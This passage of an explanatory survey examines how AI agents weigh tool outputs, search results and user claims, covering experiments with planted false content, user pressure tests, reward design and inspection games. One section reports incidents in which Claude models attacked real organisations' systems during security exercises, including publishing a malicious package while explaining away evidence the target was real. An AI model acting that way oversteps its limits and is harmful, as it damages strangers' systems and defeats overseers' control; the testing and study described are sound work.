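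The search test also understates how much verifying might help. The researchers rewrote the results of follow-up searches too, so an agent that searched again found the same false answer. On the real web, a second search might find a page with the right one. In arithmetic, where a model can work out the answer another way, the instruction cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3% but made no difference to Gemma-4-31B's.

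Labels on search results had a smaller effect, even when the researchers told the models to consider them. Marking every result as having low reliability lowered adoption of the false answer from 75.4% to 70.3%, and marking every result as highly reliable left it at 74.9%. With a stated reliability of 0.10, models still adopted the false answer 71.5% of the time, although they could answer about half of the questions correctly from memory. This matches the earlier finding that models barely adjust to how reliable a news site is. Naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit lowered adoption by three or four percentage points, with little difference between the sources.

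A separate program can do some of the checking for the agent. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent's work against the records its tools produce and sends the agent corrections. The monitor reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct recoveries from 45.6% to 56.3%. Yang and colleagues had only limited success in training models to resist false outputs.

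### Do stronger models defer less?

In one experiment, stronger models deferred more to a tool. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, had agents sort scientific papers into 40 subjects. The agents had a tool, a graph neural network, that predicted a paper's subject from its content and citation links. Agents built on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) gave the same answer as the tool about 60% of the time. Agents built on the version with 7 billion parameters did so 98% of the time.

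The tool correctly predicted the subject of about 71% of papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their subject, and about 30% of papers whose neighbours mostly didn't. It also provided a score meant to flag its probable errors. The agents could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases the largest model made only one, so it read the predicted subject and never looked at the score.

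Wang and Vemuri call this blind deference, which seems fair for the unread score, but the decision to defer is easier to defend. Without the tool, the largest model was right only 16–42% of the time, depending on the group of papers, and the tool beat it in every group. Looking up the subjects of neighbouring papers reached 81% where the tool reached 71%, but Wang and Vemuri gave that method to a separate set of agents. They also tried to predict which method to use for each paper from four signs, including the tool's stated confidence. They estimate that such a rule could recover at most about a third of the accuracy that a perfect choice would add. An agent with good judgment might therefore have deferred nearly as often.

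Yang and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The larger models in the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-OSS families adopted fewer plausible search results than the smaller ones. With summaries, Gemma-4-31B adopted 22.5% of the replaced claims, while Gemma-4-12B adopted 61.4%. In one exception, GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more wrong calculations than GPT-OSS-20B.

The two studies measure different things. Wang and Vemuri count all agreement with a tool, whether the tool is right or wrong, so agreement rises when a model becomes able to use the tool properly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter agents often departed from the tool's output and were less accurate as a result. Yang and colleagues count only agreement with false content, on questions where a larger model is more likely to know the correct answer. Extra size probably helps an agent resist a tool once the agent knows enough about the subject to judge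 the tool's output.

### Giving way to users

A user who contradicts an agent may be correcting a mistake or pushing a falsehood. An agent that never gives way resists manipulation but also rejects valid corrections. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) therefore tested seven models on questions that each model consistently got right and questions that it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then pressed the model to change its answer, using the same wording for both kinds of question. The user's suggested answer was false when the model had been right and true when it had been wrong.

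Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty, turns the two rates into two separate measures. If H is the share of right users the agent gives way to, and F the share of wrong ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. The measure d′ is how well the agent tells users who are right from users who are wrong, and c is its general reluctance to yield (not the cost of a check). An agent that yields to 84% of right users and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1. An agent that yields to 50% of right users and 16% of wrong ones has about the same d′ but a higher c, so it yields less often but is no better at telling who is right.

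Two versions of GPT-6 Luna did best, abandoning a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations, with a d′ of 1.5 to 1.8. Depending on the kind of pressure, the three Ministral models abandoned correct answers 53–81% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 55–97% of the time. All four had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B almost always gave way, whether or not the user was right. It changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user just asked it to double-check, so the pressure caused nearly all of its switches away from correct answers.

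More forceful wording had little further effect. Citing a textbook that the agent could not consult made five of the seven models more likely to yield, and made four worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles could have become better at telling them apart.

Basta and colleagues then told three of the models to change an answer only if the reason for changing it held up on reconsideration. When users claimed authority, Llama gave way to 11% of wrong users instead of 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections instead of 99%. GPT-6 Luna also changed its answers less often without getting better at telling valid corrections from false ones. A test with only wrong users would have counted both changes as improvements. One weakness of the method is that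 the questions a model gets wrong may be harder than those it gets right, so d′ partly reflects the choice of questions.

Yielding in conversation did not predict yielding in action. In a second study, the models worked as customer-support agents who were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they served at least 98% of verified users. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 36% of the unverified conversations in which the user claimed authority. The agents probably did better here because the policy specified what evidence counted and the system gave it to them, so they did not have to look for it or judge how convincing the user was.

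### A false claim about the agent's own situation

In four incidents that became known in 2026, the false claim came from the people running a test. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity exercises, and it later found a fourth incident. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a fuller assessment in September, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing.

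Claude Mythos 5 planned to plant a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It saw a good deal of evidence that the repository was real. When it found bot protection on the registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but in its next step it decided that the internet was probably simulated. After it published the package, security companies' scanners installed it, and the model treated the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

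Anthropic later showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Part of this gap is reasonable, because a model that has been told it is in a realistic simulation should expect realistic outputs, and because the copies were asked directly, while the original had to raise the question unprompted. But the original never ran a systematic test of whether its surroundings were real.

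Changing the model's beliefs was not enough to change its behavior. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, with stronger signs that the system was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. It dropped the original route only when a tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

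Anthropic paused the transcript and asked the model for the probability that the target was real. It answered 5%. The action could have damaged strangers' computers, and declining would only have meant a failed exercise, so 5% was ample reason to check or stop. When asked why it was proceeding, the model called its answer a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%. When the model admitted some chance of harm in such exchanges, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

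An unreleased research model investigated whether it was on the real internet, writing about 50,000 tokens. It found a genuine security certificate, but also replies that seemed too fast for the real internet, and decided that it was inside a complete replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

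Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It checked whether the target company existed, but its right to attack depended on whether the company had agreed. It recognised that the company was real and assumed it was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable. Further evidence that the company was real therefore did not change the model's behaviour, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced its actions against the site from about 69% of replays to 23%.

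OpenAI's rule that a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise might not have prevented these incidents, because the prompts told the models otherwise. Newer models may weigh such evidence better. When Anthropic showed Claude Mythos 5.1 the transcripts, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time for Mythos 5's transcripts and 79% for the research model's, far more often than Mythos 5 did.

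### What adoption rates leave out

In the tests behind Yang and colleagues' adoption rates, the tool always gives a wrong result on the point being tested. Agents can't know this, and they would be wrong to assume it in ordinary use. Without the code executor, the 14 models got about one arithmetic problem in seven wrong. Suppose that a real code executor misreports one result in 10,000. The tool would then be at fault in only about one in 1,700 of its disagreements with the model, so the model should nearly always accept the tool's answer. A model that did this would do very well in ordinary use, despite doing badly in the experiment. It should still question some outputs, such as a negative result from adding two positive numbers.

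The study's highest adoption rate, 94.7%, is also the easiest to defend. It comes from an additional test in which agents answered four-option multiple-choice questions about long documents that they could know only through a sub-agent's report. They answered 99.2% of the questions correctly with true reports and 40.3% without any report. An agent that trusted every report would therefore answer more questions correctly than one that ignored them all, until about 59% of the reports were false. The override rate of 91.9% is no stronger evidence against the agents, because some of their correct answers without a report must have been guesses.

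Failing to mention a conflict the agent has noticed is harder to excuse than accepting the tool's answer. Even when accepting the answer is the best choice, the agent can mention the conflict in one sentence, and the user may be able to check what the agent cannot.

A fairer test would mix true and false claims, as *AgentAbstain* does by pairing tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that makes acting wrong. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. But half of the tasks call for declining, surely a larger share than in most jobs, and the scoring treats all mistakes as equally serious.

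Whether a checking instruction is worth using depends on both the share of claims that are false and the harm they do. In the search test, the instruction to compare lowered adoption of planted falsehoods by about 8 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy when the results were true by about 3. If all mistakes are equally bad, the instruction is worth using only when about 30% or more of search results are false, even on the generous assumption that the agent answers correctly whenever the instruction stops it from adopting a falsehood. If repeating a planted falsehood does ten times as much harm as getting a question wrong when the results are true, the threshold falls to about 4%.

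## Training agents to decide when to check

Prompts and labels lower the acceptance of false claims only slightly, so researchers have also tried to train models to have better judgment. Training can easily teach the wrong amount of checking, because the best amount depends on how many claims in the training data are false.

Suppose a perfect check costs c = 1, acting on a false claim costs L = 50, and rejecting a claim that a check has exposed costs nothing. If a share e of the claims is false, accepting everything costs eL per claim on average, and checking everything costs c. Checking everything is better only if eL exceeds c, which here means that more than 2% of the claims are false. (If rejecting a claim costs k, the condition becomes e(L − k) > c.)

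Suppose an agent can only accept every claim or check every claim. If 0.5% of claims in training are false, it learns to accept them all, because accepting gives an average loss of 0.25 per claim and checking gives a loss of 1. If 5% of claims are false in its actual job, accepting them all gives an average loss of 2.5 per claim, while checking them all would still give 1. Too many false claims in training cause the opposite mistake. An agent trained on an even mix of true and false claims learns to check them all, and in a job where 0.5% are false, its loss is four times what it would be if it accepted everything.

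Even when only 0.5% of claims are false, an agent that can tell which claims are more likely to be false should check those and accept the rest. Suppose 5 claims in 1,000 are false, and 4 of those 5 are among 50 that look odd. If each check carries a penalty of 1 and each accepted false claim a penalty of 50, checking only the odd claims gives a total penalty of 100, with 50 for the checks and 50 for the false claim the agent misses. Accepting everything would give a penalty of 250, and checking everything would give 1,000.

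An agent may never learn when to check, because in reinforcement learning a model learns only from what it tries. Until it can recognise odd claims, 199 of every 200 checks find nothing and lower its reward, so it may stop checking before it has met enough false claims to learn what they look like. A developer can reduce this risk by including ten times as many false claims in training and counting each one about a tenth as much in the reward.

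Real agents make both mistakes. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on agents that can search the web when they answer questions involving images. They failed to search in over 10% of cases where they needed to, and searched needlessly in over 30%. Training them just to search more, or less, would reduce one mistake and increase the other.

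### What a reward for the final answer teaches

The usual reward in training search agents is 1 for an answer that matches the correct one and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer scores the same as saying "I don't know", so the agent loses nothing by guessing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, that rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run.

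The remedy is to make a wrong answer worse than no answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the agent's answer has probability q of being right, answering earns q − (1 − q)λ on average, so the agent should answer when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the agent should always answer, and with λ = 9, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. This rule is equivalent to the earlier comparison of p with k/L. Relative to a right answer, declining loses 1 and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ, so k/L equals 1/(1 + λ). For the $40,000 invoice, where declining costs $500, k/L is 1/80, so λ would have to be 79.

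GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, can cancel out this choice of λ. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that of eight attempts at a question, four decline and four give wrong answers. If λ is 0.1, the average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the adjusted scores are +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If λ is 10, the average is −5 and the standard deviation is 5, which gives the same adjusted scores. A small penalty therefore pushes the model towards declining as strongly as a large one. When Yang, Zeng and Li used the standard version with λ = 0.1, at which the agent should answer even if it is only 10% sure, it was soon declining 61–79% of the questions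 it could have answered. They solved the problem by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

Even when an agent can't decline to answer, a reward for the final answer can't distinguish a lucky guess from a well-supported answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four upturned cups, one of which hides a red cylinder. An agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. If the agent guesses cup 4 and happens to be right, it earns the full reward. If it first lifts cup 2, sees that it is empty and then names cup 4, it earns slightly less, because the reward shrinks with every step.

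On average, the careful agent still does better, since a guess is right only half the time. With enough episodes, the reward should therefore teach the agent to lift another cup. In practice, the training signal is very noisy. GRPO credits every step of an episode with the episode's result, so it treats lifting cups 1 and 3 as good or bad play depending on whether the guess that follows is lucky. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. In Sin and colleagues' experiments, every attempt still failed in 19–53% of groups after 50 training updates, and GRPO with a reward for the final answer left average accuracy one percentage point below that of the untrained models.

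### Charging for reasoning

Developers can also include the cost of a check in the reward. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, did this for a model's own reasoning, with a reward modelled on the value of computation:

reward = log P(right answer, with the reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × length of the reasoning

P is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and γ is the penalty for each token. Reasoning that raises P from 0.2 to 0.8 gains 1.39, while reasoning that raises it from 0.90 to 0.95 gains only 0.05 and is worth writing only if it is very short.

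The researchers had a model write four pieces of reasoning for each question, discarded those that scored below the question's average, and trained the original model on the rest. They repeated this for five rounds. They compared their method with STaR, an older method that keeps any reasoning that leads to the right answer, however long it is. The new method used 23% fewer tokens with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 32% fewer with an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy rose slightly, from 47.4% to 50.1% with the smaller model and from 61.9% to 63.5% with the larger.

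An agent could use fewer tokens by reasoning less about everything, without getting better at judging when to reason. To test for this, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. The smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34% when trained with STaR. For the larger model, the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%. This suggests that the smaller model learned to reason less on easy questions in particular, while the larger one mostly learned to reason less overall.

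De Sabbata and colleagues point out that agents would need a reward that also covers the cost of using tools. A payment agent's reward would need to include L as well, because this formula measures information, whose value varies with the stakes. When the phone call confirms a genuine email, the probability of the right verdict rises from 0.95 to 0.997. In the formula, that is a gain of 0.05 whether the invoice is for $50 or $40,000.

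### Giving the agent a probability first

Calibrate-Then-Act, a method from Ding and colleagues, separately estimates how likely the agent is to be wrong and puts that estimate in the prompt. The agent then decides what to do.

For factual questions, they asked the model Qwen3-8B how confident it was that it could answer without looking anything up. They then fitted a curve that converts each stated confidence into the share of answers that were right at that confidence. This reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, from 0.618 to 0.029. The original gap must have been mostly overconfidence, because the model answered only 22.6% of the test questions correctly on its own.

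Calibrated estimates may not help an agent choose what to look up, so the better test is whether the agent gets more reward with them. In this task, looking something up reduced the reward for a right answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value, depending on the question.

| Policy | Looked up | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look anything up | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always look it up | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
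| Model decides | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides, given the estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Always looking things up gave the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest reward. Most of the improvement over the fixed policies came from letting the model decide whether to look something up, and the estimates added only 0.010. The estimates did make the model more responsive to the penalty for lookups, so it did more of them when the penalty was low and fewer when it was high.

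Ding and colleagues also compared the method with plain reinforcement learning on a second task, in which an agent must read a data file without knowing its format. The agent can run a small test that reveals one feature of the format, such as whether commas or tabs separate the columns, or guess and run its code. The filename hints at the format. A tiny separate model learned to estimate the probability of each possible format from the filename. Its accuracy was 67%, about the highest possible because the formats were partly random.

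The agent trained with plain reinforcement learning earned an average reward of 0.259. Including the probabilities in the prompt raised this to 0.268, a modest gain of 3.5%, but the agents' behaviour differed more than their rewards did. The plain agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when tests were expensive compared with running the code. It had trained on four different ratios between the two costs, so variety in the training data was not enough to make it adapt. The agent that received the probabilities adapted, sometimes trying the code without testing first.

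Separating the estimate from the decision could also help when the share of false claims changes. If fraud rose from 0.5% to 5% of emails, a company could refit the estimator on recent cases without retraining the agent, which would already have learned how to act on a probability of 5%. The experiment doesn't test this, because the training and test files came from the same dataset.

### Scoring each action against the evidence

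Sin and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs, scores each step by whether the evidence justified it. They train agents in simulators whose rules are known exactly, so before every step the simulator can calculate the probability of each possible answer given what the agent has seen. With cups 1 and 3 lifted, the probability is one half each for cups 2 and 4.

A program called the teacher looks ahead from these probabilities and works out how good each next action is, much like the recursion for choosing among several checks. The agent gets a higher reward for actions that are more probable under the teacher's policy. Before it acts, the agent also writes down which answers it still thinks are possible. The table compares the teacher-based reward with a reward from a judge that sees the hidden answer and grades this written belief, and with the ordinary reward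 for the final answer.

| Written belief | Action | Teacher-based reward | Judge's score for the belief | Reward for final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup 2 or 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/2 | Comes later |
| Any cup | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | 1/4 | Comes later |
| Cup 2 or 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1/2 | 1 or 0 |
| Cup 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

Answering cup 4 earns −7.42 even when the cylinder is there. The judge gives only half marks to the belief that fits the evidence, and full marks to an unfounded belief in cup 4 if it happens to be true. The method also compares several next actions from the same point in an episode, so luck elsewhere in the episode doesn't affect the comparison.

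The researchers trained three small models that handle images and text and tested each on three benchmarks: puzzle games like those in training, picture puzzles that the agent sees through a small moving window, and household tasks in simulated kitchens. Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 17.1 percentage points on average. Having the models write down a belief raised accuracy by 3.8 points without any training, so the training accounts for about 13 points. Training with an AI judge's scores in addition to the reward for the final answer raised accuracy by 7.9 points.

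The trained agents improved mostly by acting on what they already believed. When the evidence was still insufficient and their own notes listed several possible answers, they answered anyway 3–68% of the time before training, depending on the model and the benchmark, and 0.1–2.2% of the time after. Across the three benchmarks, the share of answers given too early fell from 76–87% to 44–46%.

The agents became more accurate by gathering more evidence, not by reading it better. Sin and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy into two parts. Answering with more evidence contributed +26.7 points on the puzzle games, +15.8 on the picture puzzles and +31.8 in the kitchens. The change in how well agents answered on the same evidence contributed −8.5, −2.8 and +0.3 points. The agents took more steps than before but did not choose more informative ones. An agent that misreads a document may therefore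 gather all the evidence it needs and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Rewarding accurate beliefs worked worse than rewarding actions. In one model, a reward based only on the written belief left accuracy on the puzzle games unchanged and reduced it in the kitchens from 34.0% to 19.7%. Adding the belief reward to the action reward didn't help either. With both rewards, the agent answered almost every time it had written down a single possibility, whether or not the evidence had ruled out the others.

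A simpler alternative is to have the program around the agent reject its first answer and ask it whether the evidence settles the question. When Sin and colleagues tried this with the untrained models, accuracy rose by 6–11 points in the kitchens but changed by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks, where the agents mostly repeated their answers.

The method's main weakness is that it hardly discourages needless checks. In the cups example, the agent loses about 7 points of reward for answering too early, but only a small time penalty for taking an extra step. The trained agents did tend to check too much. They ended 19% of the puzzle games without an answer, compared with 7% before training. Nearly all of these were games of Minesweeper, where an agent could keep making moves without learning anything new. A payment agent with the same habit would phone suppliers about even trivial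 invoices.

An exact probability also exists only where somebody has written the rules, as in a simulation where two cups remain and each is equally likely. No one can calculate the exact probability that a real email is fraudulent. A developer could train an agent on simulated emails with a known fraud rate and hope that the habit carries over to real ones. The kitchen results are encouraging because accuracy rose by 14–33 points on those tasks, even though they had no exact probabilities and were not used in training.

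Trust in the evidence may not carry over. In all the tasks with exact probabilities, observations are reliable. For example, lifting a cup shows what is underneath it. Agents trained on these tasks learn to look before they answer, but they get no practice doubting what they see.

### Training against false tool results

Yang and colleagues planted false content in the output of three tools. They also tried four kinds of training to make agents resist it, but did this training only with the search tool.

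Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. One version used 194 examples in which the search results were true and the agent answered correctly. The other added 64 examples in which an agent resisted a false result. Preference training used 327 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair were to the same false result, and the model was taught to prefer the one that resisted it. Reinforcement learning used 452 questions, each with one true and one false set of results, and rewarded correct answers.

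The first figure in each table cell is the change in the adoption rate for planted answers, in percentage points. The second is the change in accuracy when the search results were true. A good method would lower the adoption rate without lowering accuracy.

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, true results only | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
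| Imitation, with examples of resisting | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference training | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Adoption rates started at 67–83%, so even the largest fall, 6.1 points, left most of the problem in place, and accuracy fell even more with it. Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, though for two of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also tested distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's judgment of its answers, on Gemma-4-12B. Adoption rose slightly, and accuracy with true results fell from 93% to 59–73%.

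These were small training runs, and the imitation examples all came from Qwen, which may be why imitation did the least damage to the Qwen model. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found much the same with more data in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*. They trained a small model on 1,170 questions whose search results mixed good evidence with false statements. The model earned −1 for adopting any of the false statements, even if its answer was right. Adoption of false statements fell only from 72.6% to about 69%, and the change was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The measure is fairly strict, because it can count a false phrase that appears only in the model's reasoning, but they used the same measure before and after training.

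Neither experiment gave the agent much opportunity to check. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the search tool returned the same text whatever the agent searched for. Yang and colleagues started each reinforcement-learning example after the search results had arrived, and in most of the false cases those results supported only the wrong answer, so the agent could find the right one only by remembering it. The agent was being trained to decide when to overrule a source from memory, and it's not surprising that a few hundred examples taught it little about that.

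Yang, Zeng and Li got much better results by training agents to look further. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and left the passage with the true answer in place. Eight copies overturned 58–73% of the answers that agents had previously got right, mainly by keeping agents from finding the original passage. With eight copies, agents that found the passage accepted the false claim 25–34% of the time, about as often as with one copy. Agents that didn't find it accepted the claim 70–85% of the time.

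Training began with demonstrations in which a larger model, given hints about which articles to look for, searched past the echoes. The researchers then removed the hints from the recorded demonstrations. Untrained agents hardly ever searched further, so without this step reinforcement learning would have had few such searches to reward. In the second stage, an agent received the full reward for a right answer only if it had also retrieved the original passage. A right answer without the passage, such as a lucky guess, received a smaller reward. Wrong answers incurred a penalty, and retrieving the passage earned a bonus whatever the agent then answered.

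After training, three models gave in to eight echoes 29–31% of the time. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter model was 30–44 percentage points lower than the rates for seven published search agents. The trained agents reached the original passage in only 26–27% of cases, though that was nearly four times as often as before training. Part of the improvement therefore probably came from declining to answer when they couldn't find the passage.

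Training on false evidence can also make an agent too distrustful of outside sources. *SOAR* (2026) replaced correct evidence with misleading evidence in some training examples. The search agent Search-R1 then trusted outside sources less and invented evidence in 18.2% of cases instead of 16.1%. The misleading evidence was attached to questions the agent could answer from memory, so it had learned to rely on memory. *SOAR*'s proposed method, which assigns credit to individual steps more precisely, limited the increase in invented evidence to 0.3 percentage points.

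### What the training data should contain

Researchers have tried most of the obvious ingredients separately, but the one that matters most for payments is missing.

| Ingredient | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Varied error rates | Partly: Yang and colleagues trained separate models with 10%, 25% and 80% false results |
| Varied costs of checking | Yes: Ding and colleagues |
| Varied stakes | Not within one training run in any of these experiments |
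| True claims that look suspicious | Yes, as part of a larger method: Yang, Zeng and Li |
| Penalties for needless checks | Yes: De Sabbata and colleagues for reasoning, Ding and colleagues for tools |

None of Yang and colleagues' three mixtures reduced adoption. But each model was trained on only one mixture, so no model could learn that the error rate varies or how to look for signs of the current rate. A better test would train a single agent on jobs with different error rates, show it the results of recent checks, and then give it a job with an error rate that was not in its training.

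The rate of fraud affects how an agent should read every warning sign. Suppose an agent is trained on equal numbers of genuine and fraudulent emails, and correctly learns that in this mixture a certain kind of email is fraudulent half the time. In a job where one email in twenty is fraudulent, the odds for the same kind of email are nineteen times lower, so the probability is 5%. An agent that still assumed 50% would hold many payments it should make.

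True claims that look suspicious are included in the training set to prevent blanket scepticism. If every clumsily worded email in the set is fraudulent, the agent will learn to reject clumsy emails without phoning anyone to check. Yang, Zeng and Li used the same text for true and false echoes, changing only the answer, and a simple classifier could barely tell them apart. This forces an agent to look for the source, but in real life wording does carry some information. A training set for payments should therefore probably contain both clumsy genuine emails and polished fraudulent ones, in roughly realistic proportions.

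A penalty for needless checks has to be large enough to change the agent's behavior. Yang, Zeng and Li describe a reward with no penalty for each search, only a limit of four per question, and Sin and colleagues' small deduction for time did not stop their agents from making useless moves. Ding and colleagues used much larger discounts, which cut the reward by up to half for a single format test. Even so, their plain agent learned the same routine at every discount, which suggests that a penalty works best when the agent also has an estimate of what the check could save.

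Varying the stakes during training has yet to be tried. The natural way to do this is through Yang, Zeng and Li's penalty λ, but they kept it fixed during training, so a mistake about a trivial fact counted as much as one about an important fact. A developer could instead state L and k in each task and set λ to L/k − 1. If declining costs $500, λ would be 1 for a $1,000 invoice and 79 for a $40,000 invoice. An agent trained on a single value in between would be too cautious about the small invoice and too trusting about the large one.

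The false claims in all these training sets also stay the same whatever the agent learns, whereas a fraudster can change a claim once agents learn to catch it. Researchers have tried other ways to prepare agents for senders who adapt, including playbooks drawn from tournaments.

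## Checking claims from a sender who may lie

The calculations so far assume that the agent's checking does not affect p, the probability that a claim is false. That is reasonable for an outdated database record, but fraud becomes more common once fraudsters learn that a company has stopped phoning its suppliers. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) credits the political scientist George Tsebelis with naming the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as if they were a fixed risk, like the ones Crusoe faced alone on his island.

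### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one side chooses whether to cheat and the other chooses whether to inspect. Here a sender chooses whether to lie, and at the same time the agent chooses whether to accept the claim or check it. A check always gives the right answer, but the agent loses c by making it. If the agent accepts a lie, the agent loses L and the sender gains g. If a check exposes the lie, the sender loses f and the agent loses only c. Suppose that c = 1, L = 50, g = 20 and f = 30.

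| | Agent accepts | Agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | Agent 0, sender 0 | Agent −1, sender 0 |
| Sender lies | Agent −50, sender +20 | Agent −1, sender −30 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always accepts, the sender should always lie, and then the agent should always check. But if the agent always checks, the sender should tell the truth, and then the agent should go back to accepting because checking is wasted effort. In the only Nash equilibrium, a situation where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, both sides choose at random.

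If the sender lies with probability e, accepting costs the agent eL on average and checking costs c. The agent is willing to mix the two only if they cost the same, so

e = c/L = 1/50 = 2%

If the agent checks with probability q, a lie earns the sender (1 − q)g − qf on average, and the truth earns 0. The sender is willing to mix lies and truth only if these are equal, so

q = g/(g + f) = 20/50 = 40%

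The agent checks 400 of 1,000 claims, for a loss of 400. Of the 600 it accepts, 12 are lies, which add a loss of 600. The total loss is 1,000, the same as if it had checked every claim. The option to skip checks therefore doesn't reduce the agent's loss, because senders lie just often enough to offset the benefit.

The 2% may be the share of senders who lie every time, rather than how often each sender lies. If that share rises above 2%, checking becomes worthwhile and pushes it back down. The equilibrium is the same if only 10% of senders would lie when it benefits them, and those senders then lie one time in five. If only 1% would, the agent loses an average of 0.5 per claim by accepting everything, which is less than it would lose by checking. It should then accept everything, and the 1% will lie every time.

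### Penalties that do not reduce lying

Suppose the company gets fraudsters prosecuted more harshly, and f rises from 30 to 180. The equilibrium checking rate falls from 40% to 20/200, or 10%. The lying rate stays at 2%, because f does not appear in c/L. Since the agent checks less, 18 lies get through in every 1,000 claims instead of 12.

This happens because the agent also adjusts its behavior. If it kept checking at the old rate, the higher penalty would stop senders from lying altogether. The agent would then have nothing to find, so it would check less until lying was just worthwhile again. Making checks easier (lowering c) does reduce lying in this model, and halving c halves the lying rate.

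The same formula appears in the training of AI systems. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model a solver, which may give a persuasive wrong answer, and an auditor, which decides whether to have the answer examined. In their equilibrium, the solver's penalty affects only how often the auditor audits, and the auditor's rewards alone determine how often the solver misbehaves. They point out that training does not settle at this equilibrium, so they added a controller that keeps switching between sets of rewards for the two models according to how well each has worked. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

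Economists have disputed the result about penalties for decades. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, show that it fails when the inspecting side moves first. They find that when both sides move at once, it holds only if the changes in the payoffs are small enough and the choices are all-or-nothing, so it does not cover a sender who can choose how far to exaggerate.

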